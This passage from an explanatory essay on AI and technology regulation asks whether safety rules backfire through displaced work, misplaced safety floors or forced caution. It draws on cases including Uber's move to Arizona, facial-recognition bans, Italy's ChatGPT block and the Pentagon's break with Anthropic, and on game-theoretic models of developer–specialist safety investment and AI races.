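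In the last row, escaped work is exactly as dangerous as it was before the rule, so even if all of it escapes, the rule is only futile. A critic who claims a backfire has to show that h2 is higher than h0. It isn't enough that the work is now free of the rule, because it was free of it before. Something else must have made the work more dangerous. The new location may lack other protections that the old one had, or the firm that picks up the work may be less careful than the firm that dropped it. People who evade a ban may also hide their work from colleagues who would have caught their mistakes.

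The formula assumes that all the work continues somewhere. If the rule in the first example makes firms abandon 20 units, while 40 escape and 40 stay, the total is 880 injuries. The rule has then reduced injuries, even though the share that escaped is at the threshold. This total doesn't account for any benefit the abandoned work would have had.

It also counts everyone's injuries equally, which a local regulator may not do. A state that only wants to protect its own residents can consider it a success when a dangerous test moves elsewhere, even if people in a neighboring state are worse off.

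### Uber leaves San Francisco

Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco in mid-December 2016 without the permit that California required. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, the company argued that the permit applied only to cars that could drive with nobody controlling or monitoring them. It compared its cars to Teslas with Autopilot driver assistance. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed. Under the permit system, the state knew which cars on the road were test vehicles, and companies had to report data about them.

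On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. The DMV said it should not have issued the registrations, because Uber had not properly marked the cars as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). The next day Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had signed an executive order in 2015 to encourage tests of self-driving cars. He welcomed Uber's cars with "open arms and wide open roads" (Automotive Fleet, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*).

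The permit requirement that Uber refused was light. The DMV offered to help with the application and said it could issue a permit in less than 72 hours, so delay can hardly explain why Uber left (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). Uber may have wanted to avoid reporting data, or it may have resented how the DMV classified its cars, which would be closer to reactance than to weighing the permit's drawbacks.

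### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber Volvo was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg began to cross the road with her bicycle, outside a crosswalk. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a cyclist, but never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

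The system determined 1.2 seconds before the crash that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The NTSB listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving, all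 of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

Uber controlled most of what went wrong. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention but rarely checked the recordings. It had also removed the second operator from its cars. The San Francisco plan had put two people in the front seats, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). After the crash Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again, all of which it could have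 done earlier and in any state.

All 16 cars left, so s was 100 percent for this fleet. California's rule therefore backfired only if h2 was higher than h0, meaning that Uber's tests in Arizona were more dangerous than the tests it would have run in San Francisco without the permit rule. Uber would have had the same software and safety culture in either place. Arizona did not check the company's plans, and California would not have checked them without the rule.

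The roads in Tempe and San Francisco differed, but it is hard to say which were more dangerous for pedestrians. A car travelling at 45 miles an hour is more likely to kill a pedestrian than one in slow city traffic, but San Francisco has many more pedestrians. The city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in a day at the crash site, which may have been more than usual because of a concert nearby. No pedestrian had been killed or injured there in the previous ten years. One death is also far too few to estimate a death rate.

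Uber might have been safer if it had stayed in California and accepted a permit, but this is uncertain. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators and have a group of experts review it before testing began. A permit that the DMV could issue within three days probably did not involve that kind of scrutiny, so h1 may have been only slightly lower than h0.

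In this case, testing moved out of California and a death followed, with weak state oversight as one contributing factor. This does not establish that California's rule made testing more dangerous overall. The rule may well have achieved the narrower aim of protecting people on Californian roads.

Uber announced in May 2018 that it would end its tests in Arizona, according to *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision*. To narrow the gap between states, the NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to require and evaluate companies' safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time. It also wanted other states to hear about the crash and adopt the application process it had recommended to Arizona. Such a safety floor would lower h2, and if h2 fell to h0 or below, displacement could no longer cause a backfire.

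### Police who asked their neighbours

A rule can shift work to organizations it doesn't cover, even if no one relocates. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. The ordinance, quoted in Ellis's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, stated that the danger to civil rights from facial recognition "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that the technology would worsen racial injustice. By 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for such bans. But the bans did not bind police elsewhere, and officers under a ban could ask those police for help. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) reported that police under some of the Massachusetts bans believed they could still use results from other agencies.

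MacMillan (2024), writing in The Washington Post, used police documents to show how this happened in two cities. San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin's police received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. One Austin detective wrote that colleagues in the robbery unit had told him whom to contact.

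Some of Austin's searches produced matches, and prosecutors charged at least two of the men identified. One of them said he was innocent and was awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared. Austin's council had foreseen the problem and banned its employees from using both facial recognition and information obtained through it. The officers used such information anyway, so the ban failed more because of weak enforcement than because of its wording.

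The bans aim to prevent searches that lead police to the wrong person or subject people to surveillance without good reason. An outsourced search could well be worse than an in-house one, because the officer who runs it may know little about the case and the officer who receives the results has a reason to conceal where the lead came from. The chief executive of Clearview AI, the company whose software Leander used, warned customers that sharing results with untrained people could lead to more mistakes.

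Suppose an outsourced search is twice as hazardous as an in-house one (h0 = 1, h2 = 2) and the ban stops every in-house search (h1 = 0). The ban then backfires if officers outsource more than half of the searches they would have run without it. Thirteen searches would be more than half only if Austin's police would otherwise have run fewer than 26 in those 20 months, which seems unlikely for a city of almost a million people.

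But MacMillan's count is a minimum, because police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said the city's police also sent pictures of suspects to other agencies, which might run searches without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Going by the documented numbers, some searches got around the bans, but the bans did not backfire.

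### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 to protect privacy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Italians could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Many Italians evidently considered getting round the ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used search patterns in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On the first working day, searches were 52 points above this estimate on Google's relative scale, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, hardly changed, but the number of people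 connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so these figures are better evidence that people looked for a way round the ban than of how many succeeded.

The same paper studied about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Its easily repeated claim that the ban halved the output of Italian programmers applies only to releases of finished versions of programs, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 percent of these users released something on a typical day, and that share fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the ban. Broader measures of their output did not clearly change, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the middle of the week.

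Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. The new paper covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed slightly fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). But less experienced programmers were roughly 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been distracting them or giving them faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty.

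Investors took Italy's ChatGPT ban more seriously. WashU's *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy* describes a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore, who compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares of the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7 percent worse than those of their counterparts, according to the summary in Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. This suggests that the ban deprived those firms of a useful tool.

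Italy's regulator set out to protect privacy, but an Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN gave OpenAI much the same data as before the ban, so h2 was close to h0. Such evasion can make a ban futile while it lasts, but it can hardly make privacy worse. The regulator lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. The ban worked mainly by putting pressure on the company, which did not require stopping every determined user.

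### From Project Maven to the break with Anthropic

A company that restricts itself can also displace work, because its customers may find another supplier. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to stay out of the business of war, and the company decided not to renew the contract.

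Other contractors continued the work. Palantir, a data analytics company, went on to develop the Maven Smart System, which helps the military identify targets in real time, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The protesters kept Google out for several years but did not stop the military from using such AI, so whether they succeeded depends on what they wanted. Their protest backfired only if Palantir's system is more harmful than the one Google would have helped to build, which is hard to judge because Google never built it.

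By 2026 the Maven Smart System also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's terms of use had prohibited domestic surveillance and weapons development since 2024, and the company won a Pentagon contract worth $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a model without restrictions on lawful military use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, allowing six months for the change.

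In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage or spy on American systems. In a statement quoted in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said its aim was "the military being able to use technology for all lawful purposes". Amodei answered that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

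OpenAI was the first to benefit, announcing its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The deal allowed all lawful uses but was "supposedly subject to the very same restrictions" that Anthropic had insisted on, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026). Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, said it would turn to other suppliers. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements on classified systems. Google, which had left Project Maven eight years earlier, was now a candidate for work that included Maven's successor.

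In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the transfer as nearly complete. Two weeks later, Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the DOD's supply-chain risk designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

So nearly all the classified work was leaving Anthropic, and as with Uber's cars, the outcome depends on whether h2 is higher than h0. Anthropic's aim was to prevent AI from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. After Hegseth's ultimatum, it could either refuse or supply Claude without limits on those two uses. The refusal backfired only if the replacements are more dangerous than an unrestricted Claude would have been. If OpenAI's restrictions hold in practice, the replacements may be less dangerous. If permission for "all lawful uses"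 overrides the restrictions, the refusal probably achieved little inside the Pentagon, and it could have done harm if the new models are also less reliable.

The refusal also had mixed effects outside the Pentagon. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart as some ChatGPT users switched in protest at OpenAI's deal, which suggests that a developer can gain customers by keeping to its limits. But Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which might discourage other developers from keeping to theirs.

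The Pentagon's designation was also a measure that risked displacing work, but in the other direction. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that it would hurt the military's ability to buy the best technology. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who defended the decision, admitted that removing Claude was much harder than deleting an email program. If the replacements turn out to be worse, the military will have gained freedom in how it uses AI but lost capability.

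Export restrictions can displace customers in a similar way. When the US restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in June 2026, a foreign customer could in principle wait, buy another American model or adopt an open-weight one. Only the last choice would put the work largely beyond American control. Judging whether the restriction backfired would require knowing how many customers made that choice and whether they would have made it anyway.

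### Why companies often stay

The cases so far involve work that was easy to move. Uber needed a few trucks, an Austin detective needed an email address, and the Pentagon could turn to several other suppliers. An AI laboratory is harder to move, which lowers s. Its researchers have homes and families, and many could find another job nearby instead of moving. Its investors and business partners may be close by as well.

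The need for talent can keep some of a company's work in a place even after its headquarters leaves. Elon Musk threatened to take Tesla out of California in 2020, during a dispute over pandemic restrictions, and the company moved its headquarters to Texas the following year. But it still wanted Californian engineers, and in 2023 it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto.

AI developers have made similar threats and then stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under discussion. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in several EU countries. In 2025 its executives reportedly discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI reached an agreement with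 him and stayed. Uber's cars did leave California, but the company obtained a permit to test there in March 2017, less than three months later, while continuing its tests in Arizona.

Threats to leave are easy to make, and a company can gain from making one whether or not it means it. These examples are also only a few well-known cases, and they omit founders who quietly chose to start a company elsewhere. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody could test the prediction that companies would leave California.

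Legislators can also write rules that companies can't escape just by moving. The EU's AI Act applies to companies, wherever they are based, that put AI systems on the European market. A developer that moves its laboratory from Paris to Dubai still has to meet the same requirements unless it gives up its European customers. Italy's ban put similar pressure on OpenAI, an American company that wanted its Italian users back.

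Some companies do give up part of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model able to handle images and sound in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though it kept offering its existing products there. Europeans avoided whatever risks the model carried but lost its benefits, and the model remained available elsewhere.

Rules tied to a market have weaknesses that matter particularly for AI. They may not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory abroad, since the model isn't being sold. They are also hard to enforce against private users of open-weight models. And they give little leverage over a government that wants AI for its own military, because that government is the customer and can choose a supplier that accepts its terms. How much weight the common claim that a pause would drive research abroad deserves depends mainly on how much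 work would move and whether it would be more dangerous there than at home.

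## Safety standards set at the wrong level or on the wrong firm

A safety rule can make a product less safe even if all the work remains subject to it. Several firms usually contribute to an AI product, and when the law makes one of them responsible for safety, another may do less to make the product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026, models this possibility mathematically. In the model, some weak rules do harm, others do nothing, and the outcome depends on which firm the rule binds. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) news report, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than this result.

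### Two firms and a safety floor

The model's two main players are a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI model. A regulator can set a safety floor for either firm or for both. Events follow a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make its model, or drops out.
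4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or drops out.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms divide the revenue.

If either firm drops out, both earn nothing. Penalties are so strict that no firm sells a product that falls short of its floor.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and a single number measures it. The developer raises safety from zero to β0, and the specialist then raises it to β1, the level that customers get. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β1, where r is the price of one unit of safety. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The two payoffs are:

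Developer: δ × r × β1 − c0 × β0²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × β1 − c1 × (β1 − β0)²

Here c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety is for each firm. The developer earns money on all the safety in the final product but pays only for its own part, so it is tempted to leave the work to the specialist.

Laufer and colleagues say a game exhibits regulatory backfiring if some floor above zero makes the final safety level, after both firms have made their best choices, lower than it would be with no floor. This definition is narrower than the general meaning of a backfire because it counts only safety and ignores how useful the product is. It requires only that a harmful floor exists, however unlikely a legislature might be to choose it.

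### How a floor of 0.4 lowers safety

Suppose that r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Whatever level of safety the developer reaches, the specialist adds 0.25, because beyond that point extra safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer faces the same trade-off and raises safety to 0.25. The product's safety therefore reaches 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875, which is 0.25 in revenue minus a cost of 0.0625.

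If the developer had done nothing, it would have saved its costs, but the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer would have earned 0.125. Without a rule, then, the developer earns more by investing.

Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's current safety level of 0.5. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to raise safety to 0.4 by itself before it can sell anything. The developer then receives half of 0.4, or 0.20, at no cost. This is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so it stops investing. The specialist earns 0.20 minus a cost of 0.16, which leaves 0.04, so it is still better off than if it dropped out. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In a comment quoted by Yildirim, Laufer said the developer can "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist".

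With the revenue split fixed at half each, the developer gains by investing nothing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which means any floor above 0.375. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot leave the product less safe than it was before, so the floor backfires when it is between 0.375 and 0.5. The lower limit matches a condition in the paper's own proof. The developer profits from stopping investment completely only if the floor is less than δr/4c0 below the unregulated level. Here δr/4c0 is 0.125 and the unregulated level is 0.5, so the floor must be above 0.375.

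Safety falls most at the bottom of this band. A floor of 0.37 changes nothing, while a floor of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.38. The loss then shrinks as the floor rises, reaching zero at 0.5. The band is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. It starts at 0.45 if that share is a fifth, and at about 0.30 if it is four fifths.

In the paper's worked example, the safety floor is 0.49 and the firms renegotiate their shares once they know about the rule. If they choose the split that maximises their joint earnings, the developer's share rises from 50 to about 88 percent and its earnings almost double, to 0.37, while the specialist earns nothing. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. Few specialists would sign such a contract, but Laufer and colleagues also found backfiring in simulations with fairer ways of bargaining. So bargaining does not prevent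 the effect, although in this example the rule changes the split of earnings far more than it changes safety.

### Stricter floors and different targets

With an equal split, the same formulas give these results for other floors:

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
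| none | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| none | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| none | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Regulating both firms can still backfire if the developer's floor is very low. With a floor of 0.1 for the developer and 0.4 for the specialist, the developer earns slightly more by cutting its effort to the minimum. A floor on the developer alone cannot backfire, because the specialist adds its usual 0.25 on top of whatever the developer does.

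A strict floor on the specialist alone produces as much safety as strict floors on both firms, but the firms' profits differ. If the specialist alone faces a floor of 1, the developer keeps all the profit, while the specialist breaks even and would quit at the first unexpected cost. So in this model, the argument for regulating both firms is more about keeping both willing to supply safety than about increasing it.

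Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has a floor that makes the product less safe, whatever the two firms' costs, provided each firm receives some of the revenue. This floor applies to the specialist and lies below the safety level the firms would have reached without it. In June 2025 Laufer and colleagues released a revised version in which firms choose both how safe and how capable to make the product. Backfiring occurred in every game with quadratic costs where both firms would have invested in both safety and capability without a floor.

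A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because every product on sale must meet it and so is at least as safe as the product customers would have bought without the rule. At worst, there is no product. This happens in the example when the floor is above 2, because no division of the work would let both firms avoid a loss. The argument also assumes perfect enforcement. If a regulator misses some violations, unsafe products can reach customers however high the floor is.

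Legislators who want to stay out of the harmful band can't observe how safe products would be without their rule, and that level can change. In the example, a floor of 0.5 on the specialist does no harm to safety. But suppose better techniques then make safety 20 percent cheaper for both firms. Without a rule, they would now reach 0.625. With the old floor still in force, the developer does best by investing nothing, and safety stays at 0.5, so the unchanged rule now backfires. This could easily happen in AI, where methods improve much faster than most laws change.

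### Why firms might welcome a rule

Both firms earn more with floors of 0.5 and 1 than they did without regulation, but a voluntary agreement to meet those levels would fail because the specialist would gain by breaking it. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by raising it to 1 as promised, but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. Stopping there would leave the developer with only 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the investment.

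Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each party's best move for itself leaves both worse off than if they had kept a promise. Laufer and colleagues call floors on both firms a commitment device because they turn the promise into a legal requirement. They also proved, more generally, that whenever both firms share the revenue, a pair of floors slightly above what they would do anyway leaves both better off. Each firm's share of the revenue from its own small extra effort roughly covers the cost of that effort, and it also gets a share of the revenue from the other firm's extra effort at no cost to itself.

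Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. But a company may have other motives, as OpenAI's critics suspected when OpenAI asked for federal rules. A public call for regulation is therefore only weak evidence that the company wants its partners held to a promise.

### Where the model fits real AI products

The mechanism requires customers who pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, no firm in the model would invest in safety without a rule, so a floor would have no investment to reduce. A hospital will probably pay more for a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger who uses the same underlying AI model to plan an attack. The backfire is therefore more plausible for ordinary product faults than for catastrophic misuse. Developers do spend money on preventing misuse,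 out of conviction or to protect their reputations, but the formulas don't include those motives.

The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves undone. But a specialist who cannot inspect or retrain the underlying AI model may be unable to repair a fault in it. Doing too little safety work would then be a bad strategy for the developer, because the product would never reach the safety floor and neither firm would earn anything. The specialist's work can even damage existing safety features. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have observed this, especially with open-weight models, but in their model the specialist can only add safety.

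Most of the analysis has one developer, one specialist and no competitors. A real developer that neglected safety might lose its specialists to a rival, which would weaken the temptation to do so. But having more specialists can also spread the damage. Suppose the developer in the example serves two specialists and receives half the revenue from each. Because it earns money on two products, it would raise safety to 0.5 without a rule, and both products would reach 0.75. A law then sets a floor of 0.7 for one of the specialists. By the same formulas, the developer cuts its own level to 0.25. The regulated product falls to 0.7 and the unregulated one to 0.5. An evaluator who looked only at the regulated product would miss most of the harm, which is to people whose product the law does not cover.

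The study does not measure the effects of any real law. Laufer and colleagues used a model because they considered it impractical to try each regulatory approach and observe the results. Direct evidence of the mechanism would be a case where a developer reduced its own safety testing after a government imposed duties on the firms that adapt its models, while similar developers elsewhere did not reduce theirs.

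The main American laws so far do not fit the harmful pattern. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind the largest developers, and in the model a rule that binds only the developer never makes the product less safe. The laws also rely largely on published plans and incident reports instead of a minimum level of safety. The risk of backfiring would be greatest if specialists faced mild rules and developers faced none. Congress could create that situation by stopping states from regulating how companies build AI, letting states regulate its uses, and adding no federal duties. The House draft of June 2026 would have done the first two, but it included duties for the largest developers.

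*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), a proposal by experts on technology law, recommends that rules target use cases and their impact, not the technical specification of a system. It differs from the advice that Laufer and colleagues warn against because it also asks regulators to consider the entire chain of risk behind each use. Regulating uses backfires when the law puts all the duties on the last firm in the chain. A law that applies because a hospital uses an AI system for diagnosis can still impose duties on every firm that helped to build the system.

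### When forcing everyone to be careful does harm

A regulator can also go wrong in the opposite direction and prevent risks that were worth taking. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this error in *To regulate or not*, using a model of a race for supremacy in some field of AI. Each team must complete a number of development steps. At each step it can play SAFE, which costs something, or UNSAFE, which avoids the cost and is s times as fast. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish wins a much larger prize. Teams that finish together share the prize.

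A team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. A team that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. An unsafe team may also be found out at any step, in which case it earns nothing for that step.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000, the race has 100 steps and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The prize is so large that the other gains and costs hardly matter, so the average payoffs per step below leave them out.

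| | Payoff to a SAFE team | Payoff to an UNSAFE team |
|---|---|---|
| Against a SAFE team | 50 | 150 × (1 − p) |
| Against an UNSAFE team | 0 | 75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe teams split a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps, so each gets 50 per step. Two unsafe teams finish in about 67 steps, so each gets 75 per step if it avoids disaster. An unsafe team racing against a safe one takes the whole prize.

Two conditions determine what happens. Careful development is better for the teams as a group if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p). This is true when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. But the teams may not end up being careful, because they imitate whichever strategy earns more. SAFE spreads only if it does better on average against opponents who are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. The two thresholds create three zones:

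- In the compliance zone, where p is above 0.78, rushing is so dangerous that teams are careful without being told.
- In the dilemma zone, where p is between 0.33 and 0.78, all the teams would be better off if everyone were careful, but they rush because they fear losing to a team that does.
- In the innovation zone, where p is below 0.33, rushing is both what teams do and what gives them the highest average payoff.

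A regulator could punish every fast team so heavily that all of them play SAFE. At a risk of 0.9, this would change nothing. At 0.6, in the dilemma zone, it would prevent a damaging race and raise each team's payoff from 30 to 50. At 0.2, in the innovation zone, it would lower the payoff from 60 to 50. Han and colleagues therefore warn against imposing rules without knowing how risky the race is and how soon it will end.

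A light penalty is too small to stop the race in the dilemma zone. A team that is found out loses only its earnings for that step, which are tiny compared with the prize, and neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out. A fine of 10 shekels was similarly too small to get parents in Haifa to the day-care centre on time.

The length of the race also matters. If supremacy is a very long way off, the benefits of the individual steps outweigh the distant prize, and teams have more to lose from a disaster along the way. They then tend to be careful, sometimes more than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that society would gain from encouraging risk in those cases.

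### Punishing only broken promises

In later work on the same race, Han, Lenaerts and others proposed voluntary commitments as an alternative to punishing all fast development. Teams may sign a binding agreement to develop safely. Peers or an institution punish teams that sign and then rush, but not teams that never signed.

In the example above, at a risk of 0.6, two teams that keep an agreement earn 50 each, compared with 30 each if both rush. A team that signed and then rushed would earn 60 against a careful rival, so a penalty worth more than 10 per step would remove the incentive to rush. The agreement should bind a team only if its rival also signs, because otherwise a team could refuse to sign and overtake one that had. Under that condition, refusing leads to a race in which both earn 30, so both do better by signing.

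At a risk of 0.2, two teams that rush earn 60 each, and an agreement would reduce this to 50. They therefore don't sign, nobody punishes them, and they still earn 60 each. The regulator doesn't have to know which zone the race is in, because the teams' own decisions depend on the zone.

A safety agreement between AI teams only works if breaking it carries a serious penalty. A pledge that a company can withdraw when a competitor gets ahead does not meet this condition. The teams must also know the risk and bear it themselves. A team that underestimates the danger, or expects other people to suffer the consequences, may refuse to sign even though society would be better off if it did.

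### Does any catastrophic risk belong in the innovation zone?

The three zones follow from the gains and losses of the racing teams. Han and colleagues found the same zones when a disaster also hurts the other teams in the race. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the race, and counting their losses in the example changes the result a great deal.

Let h be the harm that one team's disaster does to outsiders, expressed per step like the prize. Two fast teams are then worth their risk only if 75 × (1 − p) − p × h is more than 50, so p must be below 25 / (75 + h).

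| Harm to outsiders (h) | Highest risk at which rushing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 500 | 4.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% |

If a disaster does as much harm to outsiders as a careful team earns, the limit falls from 33 to 20 percent. If the harm is a hundred times as large, the limit falls to half a percent. For a risk such as human extinction, the harm has no obvious upper bound, and the zone shrinks to almost nothing.

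Outsiders also gain from faster development, for example when a medical treatment arrives years earlier, and including those gains would make the zone larger again. But during a delay people miss only the benefits they would have had in the meantime, while in an extinction they would lose all later benefits too. The early gains would have to be enormous, or the risk extremely small, to make up for that.

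The innovation zone is much more plausible for everyday products, which are the uses of AI that worry people least, so the argument against over-regulation is strongest there. If a company releases a shopping assistant a few months early and it sometimes recommends the wrong shoes, the harm is small, and mandatory audits might well cost more than they save.

Requiring developers to be careful can still be worthwhile when the risk is uncertain. Suppose a regulator thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The requirement would lose 10 per team if p is 0.2 and gain 20 per team if p is 0.6, an average gain of 5 per team even before counting any harm to outsiders.

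### Are weak laws a first step or a substitute?

Laufer and colleagues call a rule weak if it sets a minimum level of safety that products already exceed. In the policy debate of 2026, campaigners usually called a law weak if it demanded much less than they thought necessary, such as a duty to publish a safety plan. Such a law may do little directly to improve safety, but it may also give no one a reason to do less. Whether it backfires depends mostly on how it affects the chances of a stronger law.

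In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), Michael Dickens called for an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove that it is safe, so by his standards nearly every existing law is weak. He argued that weak laws can still prepare the way for strong ones by giving regulators the means to monitor developers, revealing alarming behaviour through mandatory tests and whistleblower protection, and perhaps making politicians more comfortable with regulating AI. But they may also cause what he called regulation fatigue, in which people see that rules exist and ask why anyone needs more.

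The evidence does not show which effect is larger. Dickens found cases where strong rules followed weak ones and cases where they did not. Even where a strong law did follow, growing public concern could have produced both laws. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some experiments found the opposite effect. The experiments also tested individuals responding to requests, which is quite different from a legislature voting on bills.

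Suppose a weak law prevents 5 serious injuries a year, and a stronger law would prevent another 50. The weak law backfires if it reduces the chance of the stronger one by more than 10 percentage points. If it raises that chance by 10 points, its total benefit is twice its direct effect. If the stronger law would prevent far more harm, as Dickens believes, much smaller changes in its chances matter. If it would prevent 5,000 injuries a year, reducing its chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh the weak law's direct benefit. Nobody can measure a law's political effect that precisely, which may be why people with similar aims still disagree.

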